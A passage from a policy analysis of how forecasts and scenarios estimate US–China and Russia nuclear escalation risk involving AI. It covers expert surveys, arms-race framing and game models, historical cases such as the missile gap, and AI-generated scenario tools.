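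Even so, Carnegie Endowment's researchers conclude that the spread comes from deep disagreement about how escalation works, and that forecasting only revealed it. The disagreement about routes supports this conclusion, because it is hard to explain by poor arithmetic. The spread in the final probabilities is weaker evidence, because people who hold the same opinion may express it with different numbers. If one person writes 0.1 per cent for "very unlikely" and another writes 1 per cent, multiplying five such estimates makes their answers differ by a factor of 100,000. Asking the same people about the same crisis a month later would show how much of the spread was noise.

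*U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) combined conditional estimates from 20 specialists and forecasters into a single model of the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China before 2030. The combined estimate was 1.3 per cent. The group then voted American deployment of nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific the most important driver of that risk. The estimated chance was 3.4 per cent with such a deployment and 1.1 per cent without it.

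The model connects regional crises to nuclear war through that deployment. Participants saw a 38 per cent chance that the United States would deploy if China took control of Taiwan. The chance of an exchange is then 0.38 × 3.4 plus 0.62 × 1.1, or about 2 per cent. This is a surprisingly small increase for a war in which the United States might be fighting China, and it is small because Taiwan can affect the result only by making a deployment more likely. A participant who thought that losing Taiwan would be dangerous even without new deployments could not express that belief in the model.

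The gap between 3.4 and 1.1 per cent also does not measure the effect of a deployment. Washington is more likely to send nuclear weapons to the region when a crisis is already dangerous, so some of the extra risk may come from the crisis itself. Hu and colleagues warn that their figures are meant for comparing routes to war, not as standalone estimates. They also left out early-warning failures, so the routes they modelled do not include a false alarm like the one over Taiwan, with or without AI.

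### What happens and what becomes public

Carnegie's crises were imaginary, so nobody will ever score the answers. In 2022, three years before it wrote its four worlds, the Institute for Security and Technology tried questions that events could settle. Its staff imagined worst-case scenarios and worked out which trends would have to converge to produce them. They then wrote questions about those trends with Metaculus, an online platform that scores its users' forecasts. A team from the top 2 per cent of the platform's forecasters answered. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, published the median estimates, including these:

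| Event before 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|
| The United States puts a neural network into NC3, and this is public by 2038 | 20% |
| China puts a neural network into NC3, and this is public by 2038 | 15% |
| Chinese troops fight in contested territory, with at least five deaths | 27% |
| An air or naval incident between American and Chinese forces causes military casualties | 19% |
| China tests a nuclear weapon | 8% |
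| China abandons its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first | 5% |

A neural network, the type of software behind most current AI, counted only if it was an essential part of a task such as choosing targets, planning a missile's trajectory or removing noise from signals. Wargaming software did not count. The forecasters thought China was more likely than the United States to take this step because it had made AI a priority and had fewer old systems to work around, yet they gave China the lower probability.

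One forecaster put the chance that the United States would automate at 60 per cent and the chance that the public would then find out at 35 per cent, which gives a 21 per cent chance of both. For China the figures were 70 per cent and 15 per cent, which give 10.5 per cent. A reader who saw only the combined figures could conclude that the United States was twice as likely to automate, when the forecaster believed that China was somewhat more likely to.

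Secrecy also limits what anyone can learn when the question closes. On the same forecaster's figures, there is a 39 per cent chance that the United States will adopt a neural network and keep it secret, and a 40 per cent chance that it will not adopt one. If no evidence about American NC3 has emerged by 2038, the forecaster should still see a 49 per cent chance that the United States has such a network. For China the figure would be 66 per cent. Metaculus would nevertheless record both answers as "no" and reward people who predicted "no".

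The problem also arises outside AI. The forecasters put the chance of a Chinese nuclear test above 8 per cent, but doubted that the public would hear of it. They also argued at length over whether a deadly clash between Chinese and Indian troops in 2020 would have met their definition, because public reports did not establish exactly where it happened. A government choosing signposts needs to know what a rival has done, so it would do better to ask its intelligence analysts for separate estimates of the chance that an event happens and the chance that it becomes public, and to score both in secret.

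By early December 2026 none of these deadlines had passed, so no question in the table could yet have closed as a "no". A question could close as a "yes" before its deadline, but neither organisation appears to have announced one. The team also forecast when each country would put an armed uncrewed vessel into service. Their median dates, September 2025 for the United States and May 2026 for China, have passed. They gave a 25 per cent chance that the American vessel would come in November 2027 or later, so the passing of the median dates alone does not make the forecasts wrong.

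### Catastrophe by 2045

The largest survey of nuclear experts' forecasts asked about a much longer period. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) questioned 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments or equivalent skill. The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which studies ways to reduce nuclear risk, ran the project jointly. Participants completed two surveys a month apart, and the typical participant spent nine hours on them and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

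Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, while a sample of the American public said 10 per cent. Participants then said how particular events would change their answer. The median participant thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25 per cent chance by 2030 and thought it would roughly double the risk. But the median participant would not change the estimate if missile submarines became easier to detect, which is in tension with Geist and Lohn's argument that better tracking of hidden forces could tempt countries to fire first.

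Policymakers can use these figures to estimate how many lives a policy would save, which they can't do with a story alone. One proposal was for every nuclear-armed state to carry out failsafe reviews, which look for ways that its weapons could be used by accident or mistake. The experts thought that $500 million of funding would raise the chance of all these states doing so from 15 to 30 per cent, and that the reviews would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 per cent. Multiplying the extra 15 per cent by 20 per cent and by the 5 per cent risk of catastrophe gives a reduction in risk of 0.15 percentage points. For a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, this saves an average of 15,000 lives. The superforecasters thought that the money would raise the chance from 7 to 10 per cent and that the reviews would cut a 1 per cent risk by a tenth, which saves an average of 300 lives.

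The two answers differ fiftyfold, but the money looks well spent on either one. The cost per life saved is about $33,000 on the experts' figures and $1.7 million on the superforecasters', while American regulators commonly value a life at more than $10 million. However, the calculation combines medians from separate questions, so it may match no participant's view. A world in which every nuclear-armed state agreed to reviews might also already be safer for other reasons, which would make the reviews look more effective than they are.

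Most participants lived in the United States, Western Europe or South Asia, with very few from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The survey therefore provides little evidence of how experts in China or Russia see a war that their own governments would help start.

### Four futures for one missile

Nelson and Kvaratskhelia (2026), in *Future-Proofing U.S. Nuclear Policy*, combined scenarios with forecasts more directly. They studied a nuclear-armed cruise missile that the United States plans to put on attack submarines in the mid-2030s. They interviewed 18 nuclear experts for New America, a Washington think tank, using a list of about 50 questions. Some experts thought the missile would fill a gap in deterrence. Others thought it would mainly add danger, because an enemy could not tell it from a conventional missile in flight. A third group said its value would depend on circumstances.

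Nelson and Kvaratskhelia built four scenarios from two uncertainties, the pace of technological change and whether other countries see American nuclear forces as defensive or offensive. Working groups discussed how the missile would affect stability in each. Experts then estimated probabilities for 15 questions about 2035, such as whether China will have more than 1,000 strategic warheads and whether the United States will leave NATO.

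| Future | Technology | American posture seen as | Effect of the missile | Verdict after the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Deterrence | Steady | Defensive | Marginal | Increasingly implausible |
| Assertive Stability | Steady | Offensive | Useful before a war, dangerous during one | Plausible but fragile |
| Adaptive Deterrence | Disruptive | Defensive | Depends on how it is deployed | Most likely |
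| Technological Coercion | Disruptive | Offensive | Mostly destabilising | Possible but unlikely |

The experts expected China's arsenal to grow and saw a real chance that submarines would become easier to find, which counted against both futures with steady technology. They thought open nuclear threats and the collapse of alliances relatively unlikely, which counted against Technological Coercion. The missile would be most useful in Assertive Stability, which the forecasts did not favour. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia therefore recommend treating the missile as a hedge and tying decisions about it to observable changes.

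That advice required both methods. The scenarios showed where the missile would help, and the forecasts suggested that the world was heading toward a different future. The forecasts also provided a check on the storytelling. Members of the group that worked on Assertive Stability had thought their own scenario was the most plausible of the four.

The link between the forecasting questions and the scenarios is still loose. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia weighted each question by its importance to a future and looked for patterns, but they did not calculate a probability for any of the four futures, so an official could not learn whether Adaptive Deterrence had a 40 or an 80 per cent chance. The questions are also weakest on how other countries see American forces. China could regard those forces as offensive without ever making an open nuclear threat, and the forecasts would then point to the wrong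 future. Two questions, on whether submarines can hide and whether missile defences work, will be settled in 2035 by polling the participating experts again, which measures whether they predicted their own later opinions. The question of whether South Korea or Japan will obtain a nuclear weapon also appears twice in the printed list.

### Too rare to score

The sceptics' objection about rarity is strongest against forecasts of nuclear war itself. In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues describe, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, an outcome to which the median expert had given an 80 per cent chance and someone who had said 1 per cent would have given 99 per cent. Ten years without an attack therefore favours the lower estimate by only 99 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. If the world reaches 2045 without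 a catastrophe, the result will favour the superforecasters over the experts by only 99 to 95.

Forecasters can build a track record on more common events. The Metaculus team began its estimate of fighting in contested territory by counting China's past clashes, and alerts have happened often enough to study. But skill at forecasting the early steps of a crisis may not carry over to the later ones. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that a Russian nuclear weapon would kill a person in London within the next month. According to the Carnegie Endowment, their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

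Without a base rate, a forecast can also depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. This happens when a reader gives each scenario in a set an equal chance. In an online debate about the war in Ukraine, two commenters who signed as Peter and Josh pointed out that listing more ways for nuclear use to stay limited would make a large-scale nuclear war look less likely.

Precise figures can hide how weak the evidence behind them is. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment want forecasters to give nuclear probabilities to one significant figure at most, or only to the nearest power of ten, and to publish the range of individual estimates beside the combined one. By that standard, a 1.3 per cent probability of a war with China is too exact. Williams and colleagues cite research in which rounding made geopolitical forecasts less accurate, but those researchers could check the forecasts against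 what happened. Without such a check, there is no evidence that a second significant figure adds any information.

### What "a real possibility" means

Leaving out the numbers hides the disagreement but doesn't remove it. Before the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, America's military chiefs put the chance of success at 30 per cent, but told President Kennedy it was "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean the odds were good. In a 2018 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, readers understood "a real possibility" as anything from 20 to 80 per cent. A committee could agree unanimously on that phrase while its members differed as much as the forecasters do. Perkovich (2026) argues in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* that less precise discussion also lets governments that make nuclear threats create more fear.

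In the autumn of 2022, American intelligence agencies saw a 50 per cent chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom Carnegie Endowment researchers quote. President Biden spoke of "Armageddon", and his government apparently began a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow of the consequences.

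The agencies' estimate of a 50 per cent chance of nuclear use applied only if Russian troops were encircled, and that condition matters as much as the number. If the chance of an encirclement was 20 per cent, the chance of nuclear use by that route was 10 per cent. An official who heard only that nuclear use was "a real possibility" would not have known which figure the agencies meant, or that preventing an encirclement might reduce the danger. Russian troops withdrew from the city in November 2022 before they were surrounded, so nobody can say whether 50 per cent was right. The agencies may have had good evidence for it, or they may have meant only that they did not know, as many people do when they say "fifty-fifty".

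In early 2025 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said the United States had been reluctant to give Ukraine long-range weapons partly because it feared Russian nuclear use, which was serious "even if the possibility went from 5 to 15 per cent". Whether that increase justified holding back depended on what the weapons could achieve and how sure anyone was of either figure. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment advise leaders to ask for the range behind such an estimate, and to ask each adviser separately how the escalation would happen. Two advisers might both say 15 per cent while one expects a nuclear demonstration over the Black Sea and the other a strike on Ukrainian troops, and a government would need to prepare differently for each.

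## How stability and arms-race framings affect expectations

An official's estimate of nuclear risk depends partly on what the official thinks a rival government is doing, and that belief may come from a story. Critics of "arms race" language fear that repeatedly telling a government its rival is racing will lead it to race too, giving the rival a reason to do the same. Calling a future "stable" might instead reassure a government that ought to be worried. Both claims involve framing, which means describing a situation in a way that emphasises some features over others, and reflexivity, which means that a published expectation about the future changes the behaviour that produces that future.

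### The dispute over the word "race"

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the risks of a race to develop AI and the risks of talking about one. It warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict might become more likely, and it looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration instead. *Killer Apps* (2019), a commentary from the American defence think tank CNAS, argued that the arms-race narrative got the risks of AI wrong and added new ones.

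More recent critics also question whether the United States and China are in fact racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also doubt that Washington has raced consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened chip export controls. In December 2025, for example, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 processors to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to Fortune (2026). The Fortune article calls the "AI race" a misnomer.

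Ó hÉigeartaigh now describes the US–China race for dominance as largely a fiction. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that the real race is mainly between American companies, and that many who promote the US–China story stand to gain investment or lighter regulation from it. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of New America describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". These motives don't show whether China is racing, because people can also benefit from a warning that is true.

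Others think the race is real. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, writes that both governments see leadership in AI as central to their economic and military power. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Chinese computer scientist Wen Gao wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) also describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into nuclear command, even as it calls on them to negotiate limits.

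The AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely because a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack before the lead became decisive, and that Washington would use the lead to improve safety.

Some of this disagreement arises because people have different races in mind. China could be working hard to put AI into its armed forces without racing to build superintelligence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, but accept that its military uses could produce one.

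The phrase also has different political uses in AI and nuclear policy. People who want faster AI development often invoke a race, while critics of larger American nuclear forces warn of an "arms race". An article in War on the Rocks objects to the metaphor because those critics use it this way. The phrase alone therefore doesn't determine whether a reader will want more weapons or fewer.

### When a story can change the choice

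Suppose two governments must each decide whether to include AI that recommends nuclear strikes in their command systems. A government that leaves it out is showing restraint, and one that rushes to install it is racing. The table gives invented scores for how well one government does in each case.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint has an expected score of 4*p*. Racing has an expected score of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so restraint is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. A government that is 75 per cent sure of its rival's restraint expects 3 from restraint and 2.75 from racing, so it restrains. If a story about an arms race lowers its confidence to 60 per cent, it expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races.

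Framing changes the decision only when it moves a government's confidence across the two-thirds threshold. A story that lowered confidence from 95 to 80 per cent, or from 50 to 35, would leave the decision unchanged.

If the same story lowers both governments' expectations from 75 to 60 per cent, both race and each scores 2 instead of 4. Each then sees the other racing, as the story described, so the story looks true even if both had been ready to show restraint. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, means this kind of loop when she calls the race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

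But the arms-race story may be true from the start. A government that wrongly trusts a racing rival scores 0 instead of 2, while one that wrongly suspects a restrained rival scores 3 instead of 4, losing half as much. This is a good reason to identify a real race early. However, if the restrained rival notices and starts racing in response, the suspicious government's score falls to 2, and it loses as much as the government that wrongly trusted its rival.

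Now suppose that racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so a story about the rival's intentions doesn't change which choice is better. Both sides would still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply a similar model to AI that could replace human thought in most economic and military work in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They find that countries are more likely to speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste. When those risks are greater than the advantage, countries may still speed up, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

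People who disagree about race language therefore partly disagree about which game the governments are playing. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually might score racing against a restrained rival at 3, while someone who expects a decisive lead might score it at 5. A story can also change this score. If it raises the score from 3 to 3.5, a government must be 80 per cent confident that its rival will show restraint, instead of 67 per cent, before it does the same. A government that is 75 per cent confident will then race, even though its opinion of its rival has not changed.

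Beliefs about the rival can also matter in a prisoner's dilemma if the governments play it repeatedly. Suppose each government shows restraint until the other races, then races in every later round. A government that breaks this arrangement gains 1 point at once and loses 2 in each round that follows. Restraint is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one-third, but only if each government expects the other to keep to the arrangement and can detect a breach.

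### What people do when the words change

Some of the best evidence that a name can change behaviour comes from outside AI. In an experiment published in 2004, the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had students play a prisoner's dilemma for money, calling it the "Community Game" for some players and the "Wall Street Game" for others. The payoffs were the same, but about two-thirds of the first group cooperated at the start, compared with about one-third of the second. However, the sums were small, so the students had little to lose by trusting the name.

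*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave once a race is under way. In each round, each player in a pair chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

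The researchers had predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that attitudes to risk would explain who chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Among the 338 players, people were substantially more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind tended to choose it more often than players who were ahead. This fits the idea that beliefs about a rival drive racing, but the researchers found these patterns only by looking further after their main predictions had failed. They also did not vary how they described the game, so the experiment does not show that race language has the same effect.

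A survey experiment used language closer to that of the AI debate. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then based at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that some of them read one of three short news articles. In the first, a senior American security official urged the country to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. One of these quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

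Only the Musk article clearly changed opinions. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with more investment in military AI by 27 per cent. The official's call to stay ahead had little effect, which counts against the idea that one nationalist article makes people want to race. The Hawking article also had little effect, which is odd because its warning was similar to Musk's. Readers may have responded to Musk himself, or the result may be partly due to chance. Three articles and two policy questions gave six comparisons. If these were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 26 per cent.

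The survey also could not measure the effect of the phrase "arms race", because all respondents, including those who saw no article, first read that leading analysts believed an arms race was beginning. Americans had probably also heard much of the message before. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* reports that CNN and Fox News increasingly portrayed China as a threat between 2010 and 2020. A single article may do little to change opinions already shaped by years of similar coverage.

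Many respondents saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. On average, respondents weakly favoured both more military AI and cooperation with China, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. More recently, Swartz (2026) polled 2,702 registered American voters in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. A majority preferred stricter regulation of AI even when the question suggested that China might take the lead as a result. The poll shows that many people reject the race argument after hearing it, but not how many would have favoured regulation if the question had not mentioned China.

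Researchers have also asked whether fiction affects opinions about weapons. Montgomery and Nelson cite a 2018 survey experiment on "killer robots" by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter for the finding that people who watch more films with armed AI are more opposed to autonomous weapons. That is a correlation, and people who already distrust such weapons may enjoy those films more. But *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that those who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Perhaps people who think a technology is dangerous also want their own side to have it.

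This is hard to apply to officials, who read intelligence, argue with colleagues and have budgets to defend. One article might affect them less than the public, but a framing shared by their whole department might affect them more. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Axios journalists who recalled that President Biden's senior officials privately judged every move on AI by whether it would keep China from getting ahead. This shows that race thinking had reached the top of government, but the officials could have got it from intelligence reports as easily as from rhetoric.

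China's generative AI rules are a similar case. The final version, issued in July 2023, dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that scholars see the influence of race framing in such decisions. But the government also wanted the industry to grow, which would have been enough reason to drop the requirement even without a race.

### Two films, a novel and two presidents

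The best-known evidence that stories influence leaders concerns Ronald Reagan. On 10 October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. Montgomery and Nelson write that a briefing on the American nuclear war plan had already made him sensitive to the danger and that the film added to this. But his diary records such a briefing on 18 November, more than a month after he watched the film, which suggests that the film came first.

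Whichever came first, the film was only one influence among several. Reagan had said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and he believed from his reading of the Bible that Armageddon would be a nuclear war. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, and a NATO exercise that November alarmed Moscow. The film may have made an existing fear more vivid, but no one can say how much of the 1984 speech came from it. The diary entry calls for a deterrent as well as for preventing war, so he did not take the film as an argument for disarmament alone.

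The case for *WarGames* is stronger. In that film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan saw it in June 1983 and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether such a thing could happen. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The film had prompted a specific question that officials then had to investigate. The screenwriters had also consulted Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had warned about such break-ins for years, so the film brought his warning to a president who could act on it.

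Bill Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a 1997 novel about an attack on New York with an engineered virus. Montgomery and Nelson note that the book's premise was biologically implausible. The novel may have made the subject seem more urgent to Clinton, but it was not the only reason for the spending. Officials were also worried because a Japanese cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and Iraq had admitted the same year that it had made biological weapons.

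### The missile gap

The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 is a better test of whether an expectation can drive an arms race, because we can compare the projection with what each side built. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies soon estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the early 1960s. They meant that Soviet industry could build that many if Moscow gave the missiles high priority, but in public debate the estimate became a prediction of what Moscow would do.

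The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief in a missile gap by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because American spy planes had found no large deployment. But the planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and he did not want to reveal what they had seen.

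In August 1960 the United States recovered film from a reconnaissance satellite for the first time. By September 1961 American intelligence agencies had reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers that could reach the United States, and historians now usually put the true number at the bottom of that range or below it. The Soviet Union had built few of its first ICBMs, which were huge and slow to fuel, and was waiting for a better design. In October an American official announced that the United States had dozens of ICBMs and nearly 100 missiles on submarines, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

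Fear of a gap had already affected policy. Two months after Sputnik, the United States offered medium-range missiles to its NATO allies, and it later placed 30 in Italy and 15 in Turkey. In early 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the programs for the Polaris submarine and the Minuteman, a new ICBM. The country eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile submarines.

The projection does not explain all of this. The United States had started the Atlas ICBM and Polaris before Sputnik, the Air Force wanted far more than 1,000 Minutemen, and Sputnik would have frightened Americans even without the projection. The government also settled the final size of the Minuteman force years after satellites had shown that there was no missile gap. The projection probably explains the haste of 1958 to 1961 better than the size of the arsenal that followed.

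Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known in 1961 what forces the Soviet Union was planning. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 ICBMs. The American build-up gave it a reason to expand, although Soviet leaders also had better missiles by then and resented backing down over Cuba in 1962.

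Satellites ended the belief in a missile gap because launchers are large and stay in place. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count and that measures of its abilities are imprecise. A mistaken belief in an "AI gap" in nuclear command could therefore last longer, since photographs would not show what a rival's warning software can do.

### How a forecast became a timetable

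Moore's Law is a clearer example of reflexivity. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for ten years, an increase of about a thousandfold. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling every two years, or a 32-fold increase in ten years.

Chipmakers then began to use the forecast as a schedule. A firm that expected its competitors to double the number of components on a chip in two years had to do the same or lose customers. Equipment makers built machines for the next doubling, and programmers wrote software for chips that didn't yet exist. From the 1990s, the industry published joint roadmaps that listed the problems each supplier would have to solve and by when. The forecast came true partly because so many firms planned for it. Even so, physical limits slowed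 progress and made it more expensive as chip features approached the size of a few dozen atoms.

Montgomery and Nelson say a scenario should not require a violation of Moore's Law. This is sensible for a scenario set a few years ahead, but they treat the trend as a fixed limit, when it depended partly on how much companies chose to spend.

Chip firms wanted to move at the same pace, so a public forecast helped them coordinate. The American estimate of a missile gap, by contrast, described an opponent's choices, and its main direct effect was on the Americans who believed it. A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. If a scenario about a false alarm leads a government to fix its warning system, the alarm may never happen, and the scenario will look wrong. Sarma and colleagues list reflexivity, the effect of forecasts on the outcomes they predict, among the limits of current methods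 for forecasting AI. Reflexivity also makes those methods hard to score, because a forecast may come true only because people acted on it.

### Which nuclear history to borrow

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons can reach very different policies from the same history. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence first. Other writers draw on the 1946 Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities, or on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Hatz also describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal adapted from mutual assured destruction in which rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to attack the infrastructure AI depends on.

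Comparing AI to the Manhattan Project draws attention to speed and secrecy, while comparing it to the Baruch Plan draws attention to agreement. Hatz argues that such analogies can be useful even when the technologies differ, because they provide concepts such as deterrence and let people discuss ambitious ideas that might otherwise seem naive. They can also serve as warnings. Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, so a plan that locked in one country's lead in AI would probably fail for the same reason.

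The analogies are least reliable for inspection. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but AI is software that private companies develop and anyone can copy. Several scholars reviewed by Hatz therefore suggest monitoring advanced chips, which are physical objects made by a few suppliers. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and monitoring them would not reveal whether a government had connected an AI program to its nuclear command.

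### Can "stable" make people complacent?

In the restraint game, a reassuring story can persuade a government to show restraint. Both sides benefit if the rival does the same, but if the rival is racing, the government gets the worst score in the table.

Rendall and colleagues think something like this has happened with nuclear deterrence. They argue that the long absence of nuclear war has led societies to behave as if deterrence will always work, although it is almost certain to fail eventually. At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be about 63 per cent. The conclusion that deterrence is almost certain to fail depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first year and halved every year after that, the cumulative risk would never reach 2 per cent.

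They also give a reason complacency could help. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may neglect its dangers, but they are less likely to attack a rival to stop it from building one.

The title of the Institute for Security and Technology's AI Stability Zone scenario could encourage complacency. Someone who remembers only the title might expect a calm world, but in the scenario AI errors have already brought two crises close to nuclear use. It is also unclear from the title whether the stability applies in a crisis, in peacetime or both. A plainer title, such as "Widespread AI under strict rules", would describe the world without implying how safe it is.

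An organiser could test whether such labels matter by giving half the participants the scenarios with their original titles and the other half the same scenarios labelled only with letters. Each person would then estimate the chance that a rival will show restraint and say how much the government should spend on checking its warning systems. The organiser would need about 150 people in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift from 60 to 75 per cent in the share who expect restraint, and the Institute's workshop had just over 60 in total.

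## Whether AI can widen the range of scenarios

The Institute for Security and Technology's participants had four worlds to consider, and giving those worlds new titles would not add another. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, a workshop usually produces three to five stories because a small group of experts has time for only a few factors. They add that the group can't meet again whenever conditions change. Some analysts therefore want to use AI to write scenarios or act them out.

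In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Leo Keay argues that AI analysts "could examine millions" of scenarios where people now examine a handful. He wants them to map the routes by which a crisis could escalate, with the losses and risks of each, but doesn't expect them to predict who will use nuclear weapons.

Keay has tried this on a smaller scale. He gives a language model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, has it weigh escalation against restraint, and repeats the process hundreds of times under varying conditions. One of his scenarios is a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. In the simulations, leaders tended to turn to nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the regional war, well before the state itself was in danger. The strikes were usually limited, and the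 crises most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

Keay reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises with people. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he had drawn on such exercises in designing the simulations. It is also little evidence that simulations can find futures people miss, since it only shows them matching what people already think. If 60 runs in 100 end in stalemate, that result reflects the model and its instructions, and does not mean that a real war has a 60 per cent chance of ending that way.

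The main objections to machine-written scenarios concern their effect on readers. A staff that can generate a detailed nuclear war scenario every day may come to see unlikely paths as normal and build them into its plans. In a crisis, software could turn an ambiguous event, such as launchers leaving their garrison, into a fluent account of an enemy preparing to attack. If both governments used such software, each side's precautions would seem to confirm the other side's account. Several AI systems might also produce similar scenarios only because they were trained on the same texts.

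The evidence for these fears is indirect. In aviation and medicine, people often defer to automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. But in a 2024 wargame about Taiwan, players delayed their decisions to examine the reasoning behind an AI's recommendations. Software that produces scenarios with little effort could also correct a bias, by writing the dull cases in which a crisis dies down, which people rarely bother to write.

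AI could help scenario planners by producing more stories, predicting what human leaders would do, and showing how AI advisers behave, but each use needs different evidence.

### Eight futures in eight seconds

Polyscene, the program that Abdelwahed and colleagues described in October 2026, produces more stories by using a logic solver instead of a language model. The solver searches every chain of events that a set of rules allows.

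1. The researchers chose the actors: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, which make 15 pairs.
2. They defined 65 types of event, from public statements to attacks, based on a standard scheme for classifying news reports. Each event has conditions. A country cannot attack another out of nowhere, for example, because some earlier pressure has to come first.
3. A script read a week of news and rated each pair as neutral, tense, hostile or in conflict.
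4. The researchers limited each story to five events.
5. The solver returned one story for each distinct outcome, meaning each combination of pairs at war at the end.

The solver enforces the usual tests of a good scenario as rules. Every action must serve its actor's aims, respond to another country's action or enable something that does. The story must also include a change to a trade partnership or an economy and, because the expected outcome is peace, end with at least one war.

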